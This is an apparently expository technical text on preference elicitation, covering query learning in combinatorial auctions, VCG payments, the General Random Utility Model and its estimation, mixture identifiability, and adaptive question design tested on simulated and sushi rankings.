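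Suppose the bidder with the three-bundle list competes with a rival who wants only item d, at 6. Both estimates start at zero, so everything is free. The first bidder asks for all four items and the rival asks for d. Stripping these bundles gives estimates of 5 for the full set and 6 for d. The rival should get d and the first bidder the other three items, based on these estimates. The first bidder's price is now 5 for the full set, which would leave no surplus, and zero for any smaller bundle. {a, b, c} is worth 4 to this bidder because it contains b. Both bidders accept, and the auction ends with a total value of 10, the highest possible. The auctioneer has learned nothing about {b} or {a, c} and still estimates {a, b, c} at zero.

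In the worst case, the auction continues until the proxies have learned every valuation completely. How long that takes depends on the format a proxy uses to store its estimate. If ten items each add $1 to a bundle's value, a sum needs ten terms, while a list of wanted bundles needs 1,023 entries. If the bidder wants any one of the ten items and no more, the list needs ten entries and the sum needs 1,023 terms. Lahaie and Parkes, in *A Modular Framework for Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2008), tested both formats in simulated auctions. When items were mostly worth more together, proxies that used sums finished in under a minute, while proxies that used lists had not finished after 24 hours. Lists could do far better than sums when items were substitutes. The auctioneer therefore needs some idea of the bidders' preferences before choosing a format.

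### Preferences that value queries can learn

With that kind of prior knowledge, value queries alone are sometimes enough. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, considered a shopping agent that has to learn what its user wants from a holiday. A flight to Hawaii is worth little without a hotel there, and a second flight on the same day adds nothing. They described such preferences with a formula built from three operations. SUM adds values, MAX takes the highest, and ALL adds values but gives zero if any part is missing. For example,

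ALL(2x₁, MAX(10x₂, 4x₃))

gives 12 for items 1 and 2, 6 for items 1 and 3, and nothing for items 2 and 3. The formula is *read-once*, meaning that each item appears in it only once.

Learning a read-once formula of this kind takes on the order of n² value queries for n items. The method is simplest without ALL, when the auctioneer asks only about single items and pairs. If a pair is worth the sum of its two values, a SUM joins the items in the formula. If it is worth only the higher value, a MAX joins them. These relations determine the whole formula, so 20 items take 210 questions instead of about a million. Even when the preferences are known, finding the best division may require a lot of computing. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that, for two bidders with read-once preferences, guaranteeing more than half the best total is NP-hard. If one bidder is linear, as when a shopping agent buys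 items at fixed prices, the computation is quick.

Their other class, *Toolbox DNF*, is like a DNF preference, except that a set is worth the sum of the values of all the listed bundles it contains, instead of the value of the best one. A drug company might value patents this way, because each medicine needs certain patents and each medicine it can make adds revenue. The auctioneer can learn a list of m bundles with about m × n value queries and no equivalence queries. The value of the full set is the sum of the values of all the listed bundles, so if the bundles found so far add up to less, at least one is missing. With an ordinary DNF preference, the full set's value is only the value of the best bundle.

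Blum and colleagues also report results from *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004). If two classes of valuation can each be learned with polynomially many value queries, so can the combined class, even when the auctioneer doesn't know which of the two a bidder belongs to. Valuations in which items interact only in groups of up to a fixed size are also learnable. *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi, 2005) found that learning takes more than polynomially many value queries if the group size can grow with the number of items. Santi and colleagues also found very restricted classes that still take exponentially many queries, so a class that is simple to describe can still be hard to learn.

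### From yes-or-no preferences to dollar values

An auctioneer can extend the results for $1-or-nothing bidders to other values by setting a target for each bidder, such as a share worth at least $30 to the first and one worth at least $50 to the second. Each share then either meets its target or doesn't, so a method for yes-or-no preferences can find a split that meets both targets if one exists.

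Theorem 8 gives the cost of this approach. If the yes-or-no problem takes k value queries and each bidder's valuation has at most m different values, the best division takes at most

2 + 4(k + 2)m²

value queries. With k = 20 and m = 5, that is 2,202. The auctioneer doesn't need to know the possible values in advance. The search starts from the value of the empty bundle and looks for splits that beat the values found so far, and each new split it finds reveals another value.

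The approach fails when bundles can have exponentially many different values. In Theorem 9, n items have known basic values of $1, $2, $4 and so on, and each bidder will pay an extra 50 cents for one special bundle. With ten items, every split is worth $1,023 before the bonuses. To find the best split, the auctioneer must find a special bundle, which can take 2^n − 1 value queries, or 1,023 for ten items. The yes-or-no version asks whether a bundle is worth at least some target. Every bundle has a different basic value in whole dollars, and 50 cents never lifts a bundle past the next one, so the answer is yes for every bundle above some cut-off in basic value and no for the rest. Binary search finds the cut-off in at most n + 1 queries, or 11 for ten items.

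Asking the 1,023 questions can raise the total by at most $1, or less than 0.1%. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* recommends that a system ignore information when the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision. But in an auction, settling for a division that is only approximately the best can give bidders a reason to lie.

### Payments that reward honest answers

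If the auctioneer charged nothing, bidders would exaggerate to win more items. If bidders paid whatever they said a bundle was worth, they would understate their values to make a profit. Asking questions one at a time creates another problem, because a question can reveal what other bidders have said. For example, a bidder asked to value everything except one pair of shoes may guess that someone else wants that pair.

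Blum and colleagues rely on a method by Conen and Sandholm that uses *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments*. Each bidder pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value that the others receive:

payment = (others' best total without this bidder) − (others' total in the chosen division)

In the earlier auction of a pair of shoes, the bidder who values the pair at $60 beats a linear rival who values each shoe at $20. The rival misses out on shoes worth $40 to them, so the winner pays $40. The winner would pay the same after claiming a value of $100, but would lose the pair and the $20 profit by claiming $35.

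With these payments, a bidder's profit is the total value of the chosen division minus an amount that the bidder cannot influence:

profit = (own value + others' total in the chosen division) − (others' best total without this bidder)

The bidder therefore wants the auctioneer to choose the division with the highest total value, and answering truthfully helps the auctioneer find it. To compute the payments, the auctioneer must also find the best division with each bidder left out in turn. An auction with k bidders then involves k + 1 elicitation problems instead of one, so if each takes a polynomial number of questions, the total is also polynomial. With only two bidders, leaving one out means the other gets everything, so the auctioneer only needs to ask each bidder one extra question, their value for the full set.

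Honesty is then an *ex post equilibrium*, meaning that a bidder does best by answering truthfully as long as the others do, whatever the others' valuations are. Honesty may not be best if others behave strangely. For example, if one bidder always drops out after hearing a certain series of questions, another might profit from false answers that lead the auctioneer to ask those questions. The argument also assumes that bidders know their own values, care only about value minus price, and don't mind who gets the other items. A telecoms company that wants to keep a licence away from a competitor violates the last assumption.

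The guarantee can fail when the auctioneer finds only an approximately best division. Suppose the auctioneer rounds all values to the nearest $10 to ask fewer questions. One bidder values an item at $14 and a rival values it at $12, so both round to $10, and the rival wins the tie. If the first bidder falsely claimed $15, the auctioneer would round that to $20, and the bidder would win the item and pay $10, the rival's rounded value, for a gain of $4.

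Lahaie and Parkes left incentives out of their 2004 auction, but *More on the Power of Demand Queries in Combinatorial Auctions* (Lahaie, Constantin and Parkes, 2005) addresses them. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) notes that policymakers often choose auctions that don't guarantee honest bidding because they want simple, transparent rules.

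### What exact answers assume about people

Even with honest bidders, the stripping procedure works only if they can tell whether two bundles are worth exactly the same. If a bidder says that a bundle is worth $60 and then says $59 after the auctioneer removes an item that doesn't matter, the auctioneer puts the item back and records a bundle that is too large. A larger error does more damage. In the four-item example, suppose the bidder mistakenly says that {c, d} is worth 4. The auctioneer drops b, the only item in {b, c, d} that the bidder wanted, and records {c, d} at 4, although it is worth nothing. This false entry stays on the list because Angluin's algorithm never removes one.

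Zinkevich and colleagues bounded how much small errors can grow in learning read-once formulas without ALL. If each reply is within δ of some read-once formula, the learned value of a bundle with s items is within 6δs + δ of the bidder's reply for that bundle. If replies are off by up to $1, the learned value of a ten-item bundle is guaranteed only to be within $61 of the bidder's reply.

Missing answers are easier to handle than wrong ones. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), let the respondent reply "I don't know" to a random share of value queries. When this blocks the stripping procedure, their algorithm tries removing several items at once. This may add wrong bundles to the guess, which later counterexamples remove. Even if half the value queries go unanswered, the algorithm learns a list of m bundles over n items with about m × n² queries on average. The respondent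 must still answer every equivalence query correctly. Angluin and Slonim also admit that real uncertainty is unlikely to be random, since a respondent may be less sure about borderline cases.

Asking a bidder the same question again helps if the errors vary between replies, because the auctioneer can take the most common reply. It doesn't help when the bidder has misjudged what a radio licence is worth and gives the same wrong figure every time.

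## The General Random Utility Model: rankings that depend on who is asked

Random utility models allow for the inconsistent answers that cause exact learning methods to fail. In their basic form, though, they give every respondent the same average utilities and attribute all disagreement to noise. If half of a sushi restaurant's customers avoid expensive fish and the other half seek it out, fitting such a model makes all of them look undecided. In 2013, Azari Soufiani and colleagues proposed the *General Random Utility Model* (GRUM), which attributes part of the disagreement to known differences between people.

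### The parts of a utility

In a GRUM, respondent i's utility for alternative j is

u_ij = δ_j + x_i B z_jᵀ + ε_ij

The *intrinsic utility* δ_j is the same for everyone. The list x_i contains the respondent's attributes, such as age, and z_j contains the alternative's attributes, such as price. B is a table that sets how much each pairing of a respondent attribute with an alternative attribute raises or lowers utility. The last term, ε_ij, is noise drawn separately for each respondent and alternative. The respondent ranks the alternatives by total utility.

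Suppose fatty tuna has an intrinsic utility of 1.0 and cucumber roll 0.5. The price attribute is 1 for the tuna and 0 for the roll, the respondent attribute is +1 for students and −1 for everyone else, and B is −0.8. The tuna's average utility is then 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for students and 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 for the others, while the roll stays at 0.5 for both groups. With Gumbel noise, students choose the tuna with probability 0.43 and the others with probability 0.79. With normal noise of variance 1, the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.82. If the groups are the same size, 61% of all respondents choose the tuna under Gumbel noise, and a model without attributes would predict that same probability for every respondent.

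Respondent and alternative attributes improve the model only in combination. Being a student would, by itself, add the same amount to every sushi's utility and change no ranking. Price alone would have the same effect for everyone, so δ could absorb it. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, proved this second point for the Plackett–Luce model: if each alternative already has its own utility, adding its fixed attributes does not change the best achievable fit. Attributes that change from one comparison to the next, such as which tennis player is older at the time of a match, can improve the fit. The product of respondent and alternative attributes in a GRUM is of this kind, because it changes with the respondent.

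Sharing B across respondents greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With ten kinds of sushi, three sushi attributes and two respondent attributes, the model has nine free intrinsic utilities and six entries in B. Separate utilities for 5,000 respondents would require 45,000 numbers. However, respondents with the same attributes get the same average utilities. A student who has always ranked tuna first still has a predicted utility of 0.2 for it, and those answers can change the prediction only by shifting the estimates for all students.

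With no attributes, the GRUM reduces to the model that Azari Soufiani and colleagues studied in 2012, which already allowed normal noise as well as Gumbel. Economists had used attributes much earlier. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), included attributes that the researcher cannot observe, so the GRUM is a special case of their model. But most work in that tradition estimates totals, such as the demand for a car at each price, and its methods rely on Gumbel noise. Joan Walker and Moshe Ben-Akiva's *Generalized random utility model* (2002) is also broader than the GRUM, despite the similar name. It allows hidden attitudes, hidden classes of respondent and more flexible noise. The 2013 paper contributed a practical way to estimate the narrower model with noise other than Gumbel.

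### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A GRUM with Gumbel noise is a Plackett–Luce model whose utilities depend on the kind of respondent. It therefore obeys Luce's axiom, which economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. For a student, the odds of choosing the tuna over the roll are 0.74 to 1 whatever else is on the menu.

This is convenient because answers about different menus all help estimate the same odds. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that if a population follows the Plackett–Luce model, pairwise comparisons alone are enough to calculate how often any longer ranking would occur.

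But the same property led to the wrong prediction about the red and blue buses, and it does so here too. Suppose the restaurant adds a second tuna that differs only in its supplier. People who prefer the roll should still choose it, so its share of all choices should stay at 39%. The model predicts that its share will fall to 26%, dropping from 57% to 40% among students and from 21% to 12% among the others. The attributes help only a little, by making the new tuna draw a slightly larger proportion of customers from the dish it resembles. Across both groups, the original tuna loses 39% of its customers and the roll loses 34%, whereas without attributes both would lose the same proportion.

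Independent normal noise doesn't solve the problem, since three equally attractive options would still each get a third of the choices. The noise for the two tunas must be correlated, so that a diner in the mood for one is also in the mood for the other.

A model with the wrong assumptions can still predict better when data is scarce. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) tested a flexible method on simulated rankings of four items, two of which were twins. In the simulation with independent noise, a standard Plackett–Luce model predicted better than the flexible method when both had 500 rankings, even though its formula for the average utilities was wrong. The flexible method did better on all four measures of accuracy only when there were 10,000 rankings.

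### Estimating utilities that nobody reports

To fit a random utility model, a statistician looks for the parameters that make the observed rankings most probable. A respondent ranks A above B above C when their utilities fall in that order, so the probability of the ranking is a sum over every combination of utilities that does so:

P(A, then B, then C) = ∫ p(u_A) p(u_B) p(u_C) du, over all u_A > u_B > u_C

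Gumbel noise reduces this integral to the Plackett–Luce formula. With normal noise, the probability of each ranking of ten kinds of sushi is a ten-dimensional integral, and its value changes whenever the parameters do.

If respondents reported their utilities, ordinary regression would give δ and B. *Monte Carlo expectation-maximization* (MC-EM) replaces the missing utilities with simulated ones:

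1. Start from a guess at the parameters.
2. For each respondent, simulate utilities that agree with their ranking. A technique called Gibbs sampling does this one alternative at a time. It holds the other utilities fixed and draws a new one from the alternative's bell curve, cut off at the utilities of its neighbours in the ranking. After many draws, take the average for each alternative.
3. Treat these averages as if the respondent had reported them, and adjust δ and B to fit them better. The 2013 paper uses Newton's method, which works out the size of the adjustment from the slope and curvature of the fit.
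4. Return to step 2 with the new parameters, and continue until the estimates settle.

Suppose a student chooses the tuna, although the current utility estimates are 0.2 for the tuna and 0.5 for the roll. With unit normal noise, the utilities consistent with this choice average 0.86 for the tuna and −0.16 for the roll, so the choice raises the tuna's estimate and lowers the roll's. If the student chooses the roll instead, as the estimates predict, the averages shift less, to −0.27 for the tuna and 0.97 for the roll.

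Step 3 is even simpler in the 2012 model. When the noise is normal with fixed variance, an alternative's new utility is its average over all respondents. In simulations, three rounds with 4,000 draws were usually enough to recover the correct order of the alternatives. A run of 100 rounds on votes from a real election took 13.3 seconds per voter, or about an hour for 280 voters.

### A single peak

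A method that improves its estimates step by step can get stuck on a lower peak, where every small change makes the fit worse but a distant set of parameters would fit better. Theorem 1 of the 2013 paper rules this out if the noise and the prior (the distribution assigned to the parameters before seeing any data) are both *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithms of their densities never curve upward. The logarithm of the posterior, which combines the prior with the data, is then also concave, so it has no separate lower peaks, though its top may be flat.

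Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved this in 2012 for the model without attributes. A ranking is equivalent to a set of inequalities such as

δ_A + ε_A > δ_B + ε_B

According to a theorem by András Prékopa, if the noise is log-concave, the probability that all such inequalities hold is a log-concave function of the utilities. For independent respondents, the log-likelihood is the sum of their log-probabilities, so it is also concave. This remains true when attributes are included, because x and z are known numbers and the average utility is still linear in δ and B.

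Normal and Gumbel noise both qualify. The 2012 paper also lists Cauchy noise, but its tails are too heavy to be log-concave, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The guarantee also requires fixing the spread of the noise in advance, and it applies to the exact calculation, not to the approximation from random draws.

### When estimates stay finite

A concave curve has no minor peaks, but it can keep rising forever and never reach a highest point. Suppose ten respondents all choose the tuna over the roll. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a utility gap of 3 gives this result a probability of 0.615, a gap of 5 gives 0.935 and a gap of 10 gives 0.9995. A larger gap always fits better, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. The same happens with longer rankings if everyone puts one alternative first.

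Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the estimates stay finite. The condition on the rankings, which comes from Lester Ford's 1957 work, is that however we divide the alternatives into two groups, each group must contain something that at least one respondent ranks above something in the other. If someone prefers one alternative to another, that answer becomes practically impossible as the second's utility rises without limit above the first's. Ford's condition guarantees a chain of such preferences from every alternative to every other, so no gap can grow without limit. The theorem also requires that no two settings of δ and B give the same average utilities.

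In a GRUM, these requirements constrain the intrinsic utilities but may not constrain B. Suppose every student chooses the roll and everyone else chooses the tuna. Each dish beats the other at least once, which satisfies Ford's condition, and the two groups' utilities determine B. Yet making B more negative always improves the fit, so its best estimate is minus infinity. Dong and colleagues proved that the exact requirement for Gumbel noise is that, for every set of parameter values except all zeros, at least one observed preference contradicts those values. This example fails the requirement because no observed preference contradicts equal intrinsic utilities and a B of −1.

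The usual remedy is to penalise large values. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), which fits Plackett–Luce models to product rankings, subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of each utility. A normal prior has the same effect in a GRUM. The estimate for an item that everyone ranks first depends heavily on the size of the penalty, because any larger value is also consistent with the data.

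### Normal noise against Plackett–Luce

The 2012 tests that favoured normal noise over Plackett–Luce used small samples of 10 to 50 rankings, drawn from 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and from an election with 15 candidates. With ten rankings, the results varied too much to separate the models, but with 50, the normal model predicted 100 other rankings significantly better. On average, it gave each of these rankings about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett–Luce did in the sushi data, and 2.4 times in the election data.

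The shape of the noise may not explain the whole improvement, because the normal model also estimated a separate variance for each dish. It could therefore represent a dish that divides opinion, while Plackett–Luce had only one number per dish. The normal model's advantage was not statistically significant on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Azari Soufiani and colleagues acknowledge that Theorems 1 and 2 do not apply when the variances are estimated. They therefore could not guarantee that the algorithm had found the best estimates for the model that fitted best.

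### Attributes with more than one explanation

Even a single, finite peak may not determine what B means. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives the example of a car maker with two customers, whose scaled incomes are 0.5 and 1, and two car models. The small car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the large car has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5.

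Suppose the entry of B for income and price is −1, and the entry for income and fuel economy is 8/3. Richer customers then mind a high price more and value fuel economy more. Now suppose the two entries are 1 and 0 instead, so that richer customers are drawn to expensive cars and don't care about fuel economy. In both cases the small car's utility is lower than the other car's by 0.2 for the poorer customer and by 0.4 for the richer one. The predicted choices are therefore identical, so we can't tell which explanation is right, however much data we collect on these two cars.

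As Zhao and colleagues point out, this hardly matters to a company that only wants to predict what new customers will choose. It does matter if the company designs a new car, such as one with the large car's price and the small car's fuel economy. The richer customer would prefer the small car to the new car with probability 0.60 under the first explanation and 0.40 under the second.

Zhao and colleagues proved that B has only one possible value when two conditions hold. First, no respondent attribute is a weighted sum of the others. Second, the differences between alternatives on one attribute are not a weighted sum of their differences on the others. Two cars give only one difference per attribute, which is enough for one attribute but not for both price and fuel economy. The sushi data meets both conditions. In a GRUM with intrinsic utilities, each respondent attribute must also vary between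 people, because δ can absorb the effect of an attribute that has the same value for everyone.

Other researchers have relaxed the model's assumptions. B. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, allow more attributes than observed rankings. They assume that only a few attributes matter and use a penalty that sets the weights of the rest to exactly zero. They applied the method to horse races in Hong Kong. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) replaces the linear term with an unspecified function of the attributes, so doubling a price need not double its effect.

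### Faster estimation from pairs

Later algorithms avoid the hard integral by breaking each ranking into pairwise comparisons. A ranking of ten sushi contains 45 pairs, and under normal noise any statistics program can compute the probability that one item in a pair ranks above the other. In *Revisiting Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani (2014) chose parameters that made these probabilities match the observed frequencies. This was much faster than MC-EM and about as accurate.

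The pairs from one ranking are not independent, and some selections of pairs lead to the wrong utilities even with unlimited data. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which selections avoid this error. For normal noise, using all pairs with equal weight works best. For Plackett–Luce, fewer pairs can be enough, for example only those comparing the top choice with everything below it, because the model treats a ranking as a series of choices from what remains. In simulations with normal noise, their method was faster and more accurate than the earlier frequency-matching method.

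### Groups that no attribute identifies

People may also differ for reasons that nobody has recorded. A *mixture model* assumes that the population contains several hidden groups, each with its own utilities, and estimates the groups' sizes and utilities together. For k groups with shares α₁ to α_k,

P(ranking) = α₁ P₁(ranking) + … + α_k P_k(ranking)

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how short rankings can hide the groups. In one population, half the people rank four options A > B > C > D and the other half rank them B > A > D > C. In a second population, half rank them A > B > D > C and the other half B > A > C > D. In both populations, half prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Rankings of any three options also have the same frequencies in both. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B are also the ones who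 prefer C to D.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that two different mixtures of k Plackett–Luce groups can produce the same distribution of rankings when there are 2k − 1 alternatives or fewer. Telling two groups apart therefore requires at least four alternatives, and telling three apart requires at least six. Respondents don't always have to rank every alternative, however. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) found that each respondent's top three can be enough to identify two groups, as can a combination of top-two rankings and pairwise comparisons.

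Attributes don't remove the need for longer rankings. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2020 that two groups with attributes are identifiable from rankings of four or more alternatives, except at a few parameter values, though which group is called the first is arbitrary.

The limit matters when the data consists of pairwise comparisons, as it often does for chat assistants. Li and colleagues simulated groups that scored the same answers differently and tried to sort rankings into the correct groups. With pairwise comparisons and three or four groups, the results were no better than guessing. To address this, they lengthen each ranking by having a language model write extra answers, which they place below the ones that people ranked. They checked this placement with a trained scoring model, and over 81% of the extra answers scored lower, so up to 19% may have been in the wrong place.

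## Choosing whom to ask next: tests on simulated and sushi rankings

The estimation methods described so far use whatever rankings are available, but a system that collects its own rankings can choose whom to ask and what to ask them. *Adaptive questioning* means choosing each question based on earlier answers, and statisticians often use *Bayesian experimental design* to do this. They start with a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. For each question they could ask, they work out how every possible answer would change the distribution and score each result. They then average the scores, weighting each by the probability of that answer, and ask the question with the highest average.

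### Measuring what an answer would add

A common score for a question is its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) write it as the current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be a tuna lover, who chooses tuna over cucumber roll nine times in ten, or a roll lover, who chooses tuna one time in ten. The two dishes are then equally likely to be chosen, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing the diner's type would leave 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Now suppose that both types are equally likely to choose salmon or squid. The uncertainty about that answer is also 1 bit,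 but knowing the diner's type would not reduce it, so the expected information gain is zero.

Exact calculation is slow when there are many parameters, so researchers often use *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers respond to a small change in a parameter. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a respondent chooses one alternative with probability p, the answer's Fisher information about the utility gap is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an even choice (p = 0.5) but 0.09 when p = 0.9. Information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the total. A hundred even choices therefore give a variance of about 0.04, or a standard error of about 0.2.

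With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and a design criterion turns it into a single score. With two parameters, we can picture the remaining uncertainty as an ellipse around the current estimate. Under *D-optimality*, we choose the question that minimises the ellipse's area, by maximising the determinant of the matrix. When the distribution is normal, this is the same as maximising the information gain. Under *E-optimality*, we minimise the length of the ellipse's longest axis, by maximising the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

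The earlier GRUM example of students and other diners shows how the criteria differ. Under Gumbel noise, a student's choice between tuna and the roll has a Fisher information of 0.24, while another diner's has 0.17, because students are more evenly split. The two unknowns are the gap in intrinsic utility between the dishes and the coefficient B. Asking only students reveals the sum of these unknowns but not their separate values.

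If a restaurant can ask 100 people, D-optimality selects 50 students, while E-optimality selects 41 and includes more of the other customers because their answers are less informative. The most precise estimate of the intrinsic gap alone comes from asking 45 students and 55 others. The standard error of the gap is about 0.22 in all three cases, so the choice of criterion barely matters here. Choosing respondents helps most when the informative ones are rare. If only a tenth of the customers were students and the restaurant asked 100 people at random, the standard error would be about 0.34, and the restaurant would need about 2.4 times as many respondents to match the best selection.

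### The elicitation loop

Azari Soufiani and colleagues built such a method for the GRUM in 2013. Each respondent gives a full ranking of the alternatives, so the system only has to choose what kind of respondent to ask next, as defined by attributes such as age.

1. Collect a few rankings from random respondents.
2. Fit the GRUM with the MC-EM algorithm, and use its simulated utilities to calculate how much Fisher information the rankings contain.
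3. For each kind of respondent still available, simulate rankings from the fitted model to estimate how much information one more would add. Score the new total with D-optimality, E-optimality or another criterion.
4. Ask a random respondent of the kind with the highest score, add the ranking to the data, and return to step 2.

The loop treats the current estimates as correct when it predicts what a new ranking would add, so poor early estimates can lead to poor choices. It also looks only one question ahead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) do the same in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, and acknowledge that this can be arbitrarily worse than planning two or more questions ahead, which is hard to compute.

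### The least certain pair

A GRUM's ranking for the group as a whole depends only on the intrinsic utilities δ, whereas D-optimality and E-optimality also try to sharpen the estimate of B. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore designed a criterion for the group ranking. For every pair of alternatives j and k, it divides the estimated difference by its standard error, as a t-test does:

certainty(j, k) = |δ_j − δ_k| / √(Var(δ_j) + Var(δ_k) − 2 Cov(δ_j, δ_k))

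The system finds the pair with the lowest certainty and asks the kind of respondent who should raise that minimum the most. A similar criterion for predicting individual rankings uses each person's own average utilities. Averaging this criterion over a whole population is usually too hard to compute, so the tests of individual predictions also used the group criterion.

The paper puts a plus sign before the covariance in this formula, but the variance of a difference needs a minus sign. If the errors in two estimates tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel when we subtract one estimate from the other. For example, if the difference is 0.5, both variances are 0.04 and the covariance is 0.03, then the correct variance of the difference is 0.02, which gives a certainty of 3.5. With the plus sign, the variance is 0.14 and the certainty is 1.3.

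The wrong sign can also lead to questions about the wrong pair. A second pair with the same difference and variances but no covariance has a certainty of 1.8 under either formula. The correct formula would choose this pair to ask about, while the printed one would choose the first pair, whose order is already much clearer. The sign may be only a misprint, because the paper defines the criterion correctly in words and symbols just before the formula. The paper doesn't state which version was run. Zhao and colleagues, who adapted the criterion in 2018, give a correct method for calculating the standard error.

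Even with the right sign, the criterion can waste questions on near-ties. If two alternatives are almost equally good, certainty about their order stays low however many people answer, so the system may keep asking about an order that hardly matters.

### What the tests found

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested the criteria on groups of 100 simulated respondents with random attributes. They used each criterion to choose whose rankings to collect, from the first respondent to the hundredth, and compared it with choosing respondents at random. In the first of two datasets, the standard deviation was 0.1 for the intrinsic utilities and 1 for the noise, so respondents had little taste in common. In the second, it was 1 for the intrinsic utilities and 0.5 for the noise, so shared tastes were strong.

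The measure of success was the *Kendall correlation* between the estimated and true rankings, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With ten alternatives, getting 36 of the 45 pairs right gives 0.6.

The true utilities behind the sushi data are unknown, so the authors fitted a GRUM to the rankings of 1,000 people drawn at random from the dataset and treated the resulting parameters as the truth.

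| Test | Methods, best first | Reported differences significant at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Group ranking, weak shared tastes | No clear order | None |
| Group ranking, strong shared tastes | E-optimality, new criterion, random, D-optimality | E-optimality and the new criterion over random, with 34 to 44 respondents |
| Individual rankings, weak shared tastes | New criterion, then E-optimality and random about level, then D-optimality (below 50 respondents) | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 24 or 25 respondents |
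| Individual rankings, strong shared tastes | E-optimality, new criterion, random, D-optimality | E-optimality over D-optimality, with 29 to 42 respondents |
| Sushi, group ranking | None worked well | None |
| Sushi, individual rankings | New criterion, with the others about level | None |

According to the abstract, the scheme "increases the precision of estimation", but the evidence is weak. The new criterion beat random choice at the 90% level in only one of the six tests, and only over a limited range of sample sizes. In that test, E-optimality, which dates from 1955, generally did better than the new criterion.

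Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. At the 90% level, about one comparison in ten between equally good methods will look significant, and the tests compared four methods at up to 100 sample sizes. The run from 34 to 44 respondents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample of 35 shares most of its rankings with a sample of 34. The simulations also limit how large any advantage can be, because all the methods draw on the same 100 people and end up with the same data.

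The authors were surprised that D-optimality did worse than random choice in the simulations. E-optimality often did best, although the authors had suggested that general-purpose criteria like these two might suit rankings badly because they are designed to make every parameter more certain.

The authors think tastes in sushi are mostly personal, which would leave little shared order for any method to find. The test's "truth" is also itself a fitted GRUM, so the test measures how quickly a small sample reproduces the estimates from a larger one. It can't show whether a GRUM describes the diners well.

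### Weighing questions by their cost

A full ranking takes longer to give than a single comparison, and the 2013 tests ignored this because every respondent ranked everything. Zhao and colleagues let the system choose the type of question as well as the person, and ask whichever offers the most information for its cost:

(expected information after the answer − information now) / cost

The paper's example is a hiring committee that can't rank a long list of candidates. The system questions other employees instead, learns how people's attributes relate to the candidates they prefer, and predicts what the committee would want. It uses a Plackett–Luce model with attributes.

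To estimate how long different questions take, the researchers timed 408 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform as they ranked New York hotels by guest rating, price and travel times. A full ranking took about 5.33 seconds per hotel, so a pair took 11 seconds and ten hotels took 53. Choosing only a favourite from ten still took 34 seconds, because reading the descriptions takes most of the time. Asking about every pair among the ten separately would take eight minutes. These timings favour long rankings, but they don't show whether people order the seventh and eighth hotels as carefully as the first and second, which the Plackett–Luce model assumes they do.

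The team then simulated a committee of five and 20 other employees, with ten candidates and a budget of $0.90 at the workers' pay of about $3 an hour. They scored each method by how closely it predicted every candidate's chance of winning under a partly random voting rule. Their version of the least-certain-pair criterion reached the same accuracy as random questioning for 20% less money under one voting rule and 23.5% less under another. D-optimality and E-optimality did about as well, although D-optimality had done poorly in 2013.

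Part of the saving may come from asking for full rankings, which D-optimality selected almost every time. A comparison with full rankings from random employees would have shown how much the choice of person contributed. The simulated employees also answered exactly as the Plackett–Luce model assumes.

### Aiming questions at the decision

Estimating parameters more precisely doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers the choice between two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. A treatment can ease tremor but worsen cognition, so the system asks a clinician to compare pairs of outcomes, each described by 13 symptom scores. From the answers, it estimates the probability that a given kind of patient would have a preferable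 outcome on one treatment rather than the other, and it recommends that treatment if the probability is above one half.

Their method chooses the question with the highest expected information gain about this probability. If both treatments affect a symptom equally, learning how the clinician weighs that symptom does little to settle the choice between them, even though the system's estimate of that weight may be very uncertain.

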